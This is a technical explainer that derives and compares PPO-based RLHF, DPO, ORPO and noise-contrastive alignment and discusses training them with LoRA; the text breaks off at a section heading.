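# ORPO, noise-contrastive alignment and other alternatives to PPO-based RLHF, and how they compare when trained with LoRA

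## From reinforcement learning to direct training on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, mostly from the web, which is a different skill from answering a question well. In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

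PPO-based RLHF works but is laborious, and since 2023 researchers have proposed several methods that train the language model directly on preference comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) followed in 2024. People with limited hardware often run these methods with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most of the model's weights unchanged and trains small added matrices instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether the methods rank the same under LoRA as under full training.

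### RLHF in three steps

The standard RLHF method follows OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y|x)$ over the contractors' answers.

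In step two the team fitted a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (four responses give six pairs). The reward model is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

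$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged.

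The resulting score is a rough guide to what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they weren't trained on.

Step three optimises the language model against that score with PPO, under a penalty for drifting too far:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot|x)\big)$$

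Here $\mu$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\mu)$ over the responses that the current model writes, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and it may give high scores to bad text that is less similar. The penalty doesn't always prevent bad outputs. When Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on StackExchange questions in *Efficient RLHF*, their standard setup kept producing models that repeated their own answers.

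PPO in this form keeps four models at work:

- The policy is the language model under training. It starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes the responses.
- The value model, or critic, estimates how much reward a response will earn, so that PPO can compare the actual result with the expected one. It usually starts as a copy of the reward model and learns alongside the policy.
- The reward model, now frozen, scores each response.
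- The reference model, also frozen, supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

*HetRL* (2025) describes one iteration of PPO-based RLHF. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reference model computes the log probability of every token in the responses, the reward model scores the responses, and the value model makes its estimates. PPO then updates the policy and the value model, and the next iteration starts with new responses. The update uses the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, which removes the gain from moving the policy much further on one batch.

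Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with PPO-based RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But this method requires training several models and generating responses throughout, and Santacroce and colleagues report that it uses more than three times as much memory as SFT.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average and divide by $-\alpha$, and the problem becomes

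$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses; it just doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired denominator. A KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best possible policy is

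$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)\mu(y|x)$$

For a given prompt, $Z(x)$ is a constant, so $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{r/\alpha}$. The optimum is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is $\alpha$ higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model.

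This is no use as a recipe, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} + \alpha\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, write $\beta$ for the scale, and the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

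$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\mu(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\mu(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The quantity $r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\mu(y|x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the likelihood of a response relative to the reference. (DPO uses one number for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The distinction matters for NCA, where $\alpha$ belongs to the target distribution and $\beta$ to the implicit reward.)

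With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.693, because $\pi_\theta$ equals $\mu$ and both implicit rewards are zero. If training doubles the likelihood of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626. If the chosen response instead drops to half its original likelihood and the rejected one to an eighth, the loss is again 0.626, because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the chosen responses become less likely. This problem, called likelihood displacement, motivated NCA.

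The gradient raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_l)-r_\theta(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the sense that both aim at the same optimum, provided that the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences and the data are ample. They won't necessarily arrive at the same policy from a finite dataset, because PPO keeps testing new responses from the current policy, whereas DPO trains on a fixed list of pairs that may have come from another model. To reduce that mismatch when the SFT model that produced the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses.

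DPO took some months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted many variants. He describes DPO as now being an interchangeable optimiser used within many rounds of feedback and training.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

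Descriptions of the newer methods tend to conflate training without reinforcement learning, training without a reference model and training in a single stage.

A method avoids reinforcement learning if its training loop neither generates responses nor collects rewards for them. DPO, ORPO and NCA all avoid it, since each minimises a differentiable loss on stored data. A method can use fewer models than PPO and still be reinforcement learning. For example, GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, drops the value model but still samples several responses per prompt and collects rewards for them.

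A method has no reference model if its loss doesn't use probabilities from a frozen model. DPO does have one, because its implicit reward includes the reference model $\mu$. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same implicit reward, so NCA has one too. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) has none. It adds to the SFT loss a weighted penalty that contrasts the chosen response with the rejected one, and both terms use only the model being trained. A DPO user can save memory by computing the reference probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and then unloading the reference model, but the loss still depends on that model.

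A method has a single training stage if one run takes the pre-trained model to the finished one. Of the four methods, only ORPO is designed for this. Rafailov and colleagues also call DPO "a single stage policy learning approach", but they mean that reward fitting and policy optimisation happen together; SFT still comes first. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) wrongly groups ORPO with DPO as methods that use a trainable policy and a frozen reference model. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) classify DPO as a two-step method and ORPO as a one-step method in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. NCA is also a two-step method, since Chen and colleagues normally start it from a supervised model.

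| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reference model | Usual stages after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Three: SFT, reward model, PPO |
| DPO | No | Yes | Two: SFT, DPO |
| ORPO | No | No | One |
| NCA | No | Yes | Two: SFT, NCA |

A fair comparison has to account for the last column. An ORPO run that starts from a pre-trained model must cover both DPO stages, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Applying ORPO to a finished chat model and comparing it with DPO on the same model tests only the preference training.

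### LoRA and QLoRA

Each of these methods specifies a loss. Which weights the training may change is a separate choice, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe their technique as indifferent to the training objective. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes each selected weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks. The scale $s$ is a constant divided by $r$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the user can add $s\,BA$ to $W$, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

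A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$, or 0.8% as many. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the share is 0.4%.

A rank-16 adapter trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but it can alter the matrix's output along only 16 directions, while full fine-tuning can change the matrix in any way. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the changes needed to adapt a pre-trained model are simple enough to fit within this kind of limit.

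QLoRA applies LoRA to a base model stored at reduced precision. The 2023 paper *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, uses four bits for each frozen weight. This allows 16 distinct values, which are spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to follow. Only the adapters are trained, and they stay at 16 bits. Whenever the computation needs a weight matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies, and passes the gradients through it to the adapters.

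"Trained with LoRA" also doesn't specify which layers are adapted or at what rank. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers. Dettmers and colleagues needed adapters on all the linear layers to match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and found that the rank hardly mattered. They used supervised training, so their results don't establish what preference training needs.

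### Datasets and tests

Two datasets recur in the experiments. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with language models and picked the more helpful, or the more harmful, response at each turn. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) counts 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in the dataset. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt instead of human judges. DPO needs pairs, so its users have usually kept the best-scored response and a random one of the others. Chen and colleagues criticise this practice because it discards information.

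All of these tests except GSM8K use a language model as judge. MT-Bench consists of multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades the answers on a scale up to 10. AlpacaEval 1 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4-turbo as the judge and compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a simple program can check.

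Scores on AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2 aren't directly comparable because the two benchmarks use different baseline models. Hong and colleagues quote leaderboard figures in which the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 Chat scores 81.09% on AlpacaEval 1 and 7.70% on AlpacaEval 2.

Training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench creates a more awkward problem, because GPT-4 or a closely related model then provides both the training labels and the test scores. A high score may partly reflect a good fit to GPT-4's preferences. Dettmers and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of people and found that the two mostly ranked chatbots similarly but sometimes disagreed strongly.

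## What ORPO changes in the objective

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO after examining how SFT affects the probability of rejected responses. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open language model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, the log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together. Rejected responses were sometimes more likely than chosen ones.

The ORPO paper attributes the rise in the probability of rejected responses during SFT to the loss, which rewards the right token and has no term for the wrong ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the token probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising one lowers the total for the others. A rejected response in HH-RLHF is also a reply in a conversation and may share much of its wording with the chosen one, so a model that gets better at writing such replies will probably assign both a higher probability.

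Hong and colleagues took the idea for ORPO's penalty from unlikelihood training, an earlier technique that penalises a model for unwanted tokens, such as recently used ones that lead to repetition. ORPO uses the rejected response as the unwanted text, so nobody has to specify the tokens separately, as unlikelihood training requires.

### The loss and its gradient

For a response of $m$ tokens, let $P$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

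$$\log P(y|x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)}{1-P(y|x)}$$

The loss for one preference pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-\log P(y_w|x)}_{\text{SFT}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\left[-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w|x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]}_{\text{penalty}}$$

Suppose the average log probability per token is −0.5 for the chosen response and −0.7 for the rejected one. Then $P$ is 0.607 and 0.497, the odds are 1.54 and 0.99, and the log of their ratio is 0.446. The penalty is $-\log\sigma(0.446) = 0.495$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the SFT term accounts for 91% of it.

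What the model learns depends on the gradient. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the two values of $P$, the gradient of the penalty is

$$-\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right), \qquad \delta = \left(1+\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w|x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l|x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The paper's version omits the leading minus sign. In the example $\delta$ is 0.39, so the penalty pushes the chosen response up with weight 0.39/0.393 = 0.99 and the rejected one down with weight 0.39/0.503 = 0.78. At $\lambda = 0.1$ these weights become 0.099 and 0.078, while the SFT term pushes the chosen response up with weight 1. ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT, as Hong and colleagues intended. They argue that a minor penalty is enough.

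The weights vary a good deal from pair to pair. This table gives them before multiplication by $\lambda$:

| $P$ chosen | $P$ rejected | $\delta$ | Weight up, chosen | Weight down, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.497 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 9.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The factor $\delta$ works like the weight in DPO's gradient and shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $1/(1-P)$ comes from using odds and grows with $P$, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$. One sentence in the paper incorrectly says that this factor amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low. The next sentence, which says that the model adapts faster as the chosen response becomes more likely, fits the formula better.

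That faster adaptation is limited because $\delta$ shrinks at the same time. For the pair with $P$ at 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the factor of 10 is multiplied by a $\delta$ of 0.1, which gives the chosen response a weight of 1. The factor matters much more when the model assigns a high probability to the rejected response. With the two values swapped, the penalty pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 9.

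### Odds and probability ratios

ORPO computes odds from $P$, the length-normalised likelihood of a response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is no longer strictly a probability. Hong and colleagues' interpretation of odds of $k$, that the model is $k$ times as likely to generate the response as not to generate it, is therefore incorrect. For example, a 100-token response with an average log probability of −0.5 per token has a probability of $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, but ORPO gives it odds of 1.54.

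The averaging also makes the odds ratio differ from a plain probability ratio. If $P$ were the true probability of a long response, $1-P$ would be almost exactly one and the two ratios would be almost equal. They also converge when the average token probability is small. For $P$ values of 0.02 and 0.01, the log probability ratio is 0.693 and the log odds ratio is 0.703. For the earlier example's values of 0.607 and 0.497, they are 0.2 and 0.446.

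The obvious alternative to the log odds ratio is to put the log probability ratio, $\beta(\log P_w - \log P_l)$, inside the sigmoid. Hong and colleagues compared the two by drawing 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The log odds ratio spread much more widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, against 1.4 for the log probability ratio at $\beta = 1$ and 0.28 at $\beta = 0.2$. When the spread is narrower, the two likelihoods must be further apart to produce a given margin and a low loss.

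For example, a margin of 2 reduces the penalty to 0.127. If the chosen response has an average log probability of −0.5, the odds ratio reaches this margin when the rejected response falls to −1.76. With the probability ratio, the rejected response must fall to −2.5 at $\beta = 1$, and to −10.5 at $\beta = 0.2$. Hong and colleagues worried that pushing rejected responses down so strongly would suppress useful tokens while the model is still learning the task, and so make its text degenerate.

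"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" supports its choice of the odds ratio over the probability ratio with an ablation on UltraFeedback, training with each ratio under the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The ablation shows that the odds ratio is gentler at these settings, but it measured likelihoods, not the quality of the answers.

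The weak point of the original argument is its choice of $\beta$. Values like 0.2 suit DPO, which sums log probabilities over tokens, so a gap of 0.2 per token becomes 20 over 100 tokens. ORPO averages them, and a loss normalised by length in this way needs a much larger $\beta$. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tuned both versions of DPO and settled on 0.01 for the ordinary one and 10 for the length-normalised one. At $\beta = 10$, the probability ratio would reach the margin of 2 when the rejected response's average log probability was just −0.7, a milder contrast than the odds ratio requires. The original argument therefore counts only against probability ratios with a small $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned the scale of each method, found no consistent difference in performance between odds and DPO's ratio to a reference model.

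Zhao and colleagues also showed how closely ORPO's penalty is related to DPO. They proved that

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w|x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l|x)}\right) \;\le\; -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\log P_w - \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

The right-hand side is a DPO loss with length normalisation, no reference model, and a $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_l)$ that changes from pair to pair. In the worked example, this $\beta$ is 1.99, the bound is 0.514, and the actual penalty is 0.495. The difference shrinks with the square of the gap between $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$, so the two losses are nearly equal when the responses are about equally likely.

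The inequality holds whichever response is likelier, although their theorem assumes that the chosen one is. Needing that assumption would be awkward, given what Hong and colleagues saw during SFT. The log odds are a convex function of $\log P$ with slope $1/(1-P)$, and a convex function never drops below its tangent, so the tangent at $\log P_l$ gives the bound.

ORPO's penalty behaves roughly like a DPO-style comparison that becomes steeper when the model is confident in the rejected response. *DEGR* (2026), a later variant for re-ranking lists, keeps the odds but uses more than two responses, comparing each candidate's odds with the summed odds of the candidates ranked below it. For $S$ candidates, the paper puts the variance of the gradient at about $1/(S-1)$ of ORPO's, assuming normally distributed noise in the model's logits.

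### How strong the penalty should be

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The likelihoods moved differently each time:

- At 0.1, chosen responses became likelier and rejected ones did not become less likely. The two stayed close together.
- At 0.5, chosen responses became likelier and rejected ones less likely.
- At 1.0, both became less likely, and the gap between them widened.

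The result at $\lambda = 1.0$ is likelihood displacement, even though both terms of the loss push the chosen response up. The model uses the same weights for both responses, which often share words, so lowering the probability of one can lower the other's too. The SFT term discourages this but doesn't rule it out, because with a strong enough penalty the total loss can still fall. In the worked example, if the chosen response's log-probability falls from −0.5 to −0.6 and the rejected one's from −0.7 to −1.2, the penalty drops from 0.495 to 0.303. The total loss then improves from 0.995 to 0.903 at $\lambda = 1$, but worsens from 0.55 to 0.63 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

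An earlier run in the same paper, which trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with $\lambda = 1$, looks more favourable. The rejected responses became less likely, while the chosen ones stayed about as likely as under plain SFT. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence that ORPO preserves what SFT teaches, but the Mistral run at the same $\lambda$ suggests that this depends on the model and the data.

The choice of $\lambda$ also affected which tasks the Mistral model did well on. On MT-Bench, the version trained with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than the 0.1 version in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better in STEM, humanities and roleplay. Hong and colleagues suggest that the larger $\lambda$ fits the model too closely to the chosen responses in the dataset, which helps with open-ended writing but hurts on questions with definite answers. They don't conclude that a smaller $\lambda$ is always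 better, and they used 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

Later users have often set $\lambda$ higher. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for single-stage training of Llama 3.1 8B and got the best results at 1.0, especially after two passes through the data. They tested on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, another benchmark with a language model as judge, so the result needn't conflict with the losses on mathematics. *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which trains a small model on reasoning traces, also sets $\lambda$ to 1, to make incorrect traces less likely. It credits the original ORPO paper with the idea that a large value suits strong adaptation towards one line of reasoning. The ablation in that paper gives the idea weak support, because the large value weakened reasoning. Still, it may well make sense to penalise a wrong trace more strongly than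 an answer that is merely less popular.

### What the SFT term contributes

Gorbatovski and colleagues expanded the penalty algebraically:

$$-\log P_w \;-\; \log(1-P_l) \;+\; \log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The first term of ORPO's objective is the SFT loss. Some researchers concluded that this separate term might be redundant, and that ORPO might do better with a separate SFT stage followed by training on the odds-ratio penalty alone.

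The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback for both stages, and measured win rate on AlpacaEval 2, controlling for the judge's bias towards long answers. Standard ORPO from the pre-trained model reached 14.8%. SFT followed by the penalty alone reached 24.1%, but SFT followed by the full ORPO loss reached only 13.4%, so the extra stage doesn't explain the gain by itself. The SFT term seems to lower the win rate once the model has been through SFT.

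In a related experiment they multiplied the log odds by a tunable $\beta$, as DPO does with its log ratios, and gained another 3.5 points. (Some software uses the name "beta" for ORPO's $\lambda$, which is a different thing: $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty and $\beta$ scales the score inside the sigmoid.)

These results weaken the case for single-stage training, though ORPO can still do without a reference model. They don't make SFT redundant. The last part of the expansion partly cancels the first, so the upward weight on the chosen response is $P_l/(P_w+P_l-2P_wP_l)$. This is 0.99 in the worked example but only 0.17 when $P_w$ is 0.6 and $P_l$ is 0.1. Once the model separates a pair clearly, the penalty stops training it to produce the chosen response, whereas the explicit SFT term continues to.

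Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they added an SFT loss to length-normalised DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as judge, and by about one point with Llama-3-70B. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model with little left to learn from SFT, so the experiment isn't a fair test of the SFT term's role in ORPO.

The SFT term may be more useful when the preference labels are unreliable. Alfano and colleagues compared preference methods on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk without using one of its legs. With clean labels, ORPO scored a reward of 3,087 and DPO 3,528. With 30% of the labels flipped, ORPO scored 1,953 and DPO 1,519, while SimPO, a later reference-free method with no SFT term, fell to −3,828. But plain SFT scored 2,049 on the same noisy data, so ORPO's robustness here came from imitation, and the preference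 penalty added nothing to it. Results from a simulated robot also may not carry over to language models.

### Training without a reference model

Leaving out the reference model saves memory, but it also removes part of the theoretical basis that DPO has. DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective, whereas Hong and colleagues proposed ORPO's loss directly. They specify no target policy and no coefficient that trades reward against distance from the starting model.

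Alfano and colleagues later derived part of ORPO's objective. They replaced the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a broader family of divergences that includes KL. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, a suitable choice from this family produces ORPO's comparison of log odds. On this account, ORPO does have a regulariser, which acts like an entropy bonus. It favours spreading probability over many responses, regardless of how likely they were under the SFT model. The derivation explains the form of the penalty better than the complete loss, because it uses the probability of the whole response where ORPO uses a per-token average, and Alfano and colleagues add the SFT term separately.

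Without a reference model, ORPO also weights pairs differently at the start of training. Under DPO every pair begins with the same loss, 0.693, but ORPO's penalty depends on the current likelihoods. Swapping the averages in the worked example, so that the chosen response has −0.7 and the rejected one −0.5, would raise the initial penalty from 0.495 to 0.941. The larger penalty is useful if the model's initial ranking is a mistake about quality. But the chosen response can also be less likely because it uses rare words or an unusual format, and ORPO would push just as hard to reverse that ranking.

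DPO doesn't impose a hard limit on drift either, since its loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, but it does measure that gap relative to a fixed model. ORPO relies on the SFT term, which pulls the model towards the chosen responses in the dataset, not towards the model that training started from. This is reasonable for a pre-trained model, because there is no SFT model yet to stay close to. Applying ORPO to a finished chat model is riskier, because nothing in the loss protects abilities that the dataset doesn't exercise. The main safeguards left are a low learning rate and a short run.

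## What noise-contrastive alignment changes in the objective

NCA keeps the reference model that ORPO drops and relies on it more heavily than DPO does. DPO only compares the implicit rewards of two responses, whereas NCA sets a target for each reward, and therefore for how far each response's likelihood should move from the reference. Chen and colleagues derived NCA and the related method InfoNCA from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise.

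### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, turned the estimation of a distribution into a classification problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a sample $y$ comes from the data, with distribution $p$, or from a known noise distribution $q$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the data is

$$P(\text{data}\mid y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

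A sample that is three times as likely under $p$ as under $q$ has a 75% chance of being data. A classifier that predicts this probability correctly for every sample has learned the ratio $p/q$, and since $q$ is known, that ratio also gives $p$.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen wanted to fit models whose probabilities don't add up to one. Maximum likelihood requires the model's normalising constant, which is a sum over every possible outcome, but a classifier trained to separate data from noise can learn the constant as one more parameter. The best policy under the RLHF objective, $\pi^* = \mu\,e^{r/\alpha}/Z$, also has a sum of this kind, $Z(x)$, so Chen and colleagues treat $\pi^*$ as the data and the reference model $\mu$ as the noise.

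### InfoNCA: which response came from the optimal policy?

Take $K$ responses to one prompt, of which one comes from $\pi^*$ and the rest from $\mu$, in random order. If response $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$, the probability of the whole batch is

$$\pi^*(y_i|x)\prod_{j\neq i}\mu(y_j|x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i|x)}{\mu(y_i|x)}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\mu(y_j|x)$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so only the ratio $\pi^*/\mu$ matters. If $s_i$ is the score that a judge gave response $i$, this ratio is $e^{s_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ cancels, and the probability that response $i$ came from $\pi^*$ is

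$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

(The main text of the paper leaves $\alpha$ out of this formula, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) The model under training makes a guess $\hat{w}_i$ of the same form, with its implicit reward $r_i$ for each response in the place of $s_i/\alpha$. InfoNCA fits the guesses to the weights with a cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i} w_i \log \hat{w}_i, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j)}$$

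With scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4 and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01. A smaller $\alpha$ moves weight towards the best response. Chen and colleagues' default for UltraFeedback was 0.01. If the scores enter the loss on that dataset's ten-point scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. At this setting the sizes of the scores hardly matter, and the advantage over a preference pair is mostly that the loss includes more of the worse responses.

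DPO is the limiting case with two responses. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the weight of the higher-scored response goes to 1 and that of the other to 0. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, what remains is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} = -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

This is the DPO loss, which Chen and colleagues derive without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. InfoNCA also shares a weakness with DPO, since adding the same constant to all $K$ implicit rewards leaves the loss unchanged.

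### NCA: did this response come from the optimal policy or the reference?

NCA classifies one response at a time. Half the responses come from $\pi^*$ and half from $\mu$, so the probability that a given response came from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)+\pi^*(y|x)} = \sigma\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x)\right)$$

With no second response to compare, $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ turns this probability into $\sigma(r_\theta)$, if $\beta$ is 1 and $r_\theta$ is therefore simply $\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$. The loss for the classifier is

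$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but responses from $\mu$ can stand in for its samples if each counts $e^{s/\alpha}/Z(x)$ times. Chen and colleagues estimate $Z(x)$ from the $K$ scored responses to the prompt, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)\right]$$

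The term with $w_i$ pushes the implicit reward up and the term with $1/K$ pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero shows that they balance at $r_\theta = \log(K w_i)$. For the four scores above, with $\alpha = 1$, the targets are:

| Score | Weight $w_i$ | Target implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | +0.97 |
| 7 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.09 | −1.03 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −3.03 |

The gaps between the targets equal the gaps between the scores, as under InfoNCA, but NCA also fixes the targets' absolute values. The best response has a weight of at least $1/K$, so its target is never negative, and the optimal policy makes it at least as likely as the reference model does.

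### The target for a preference pair

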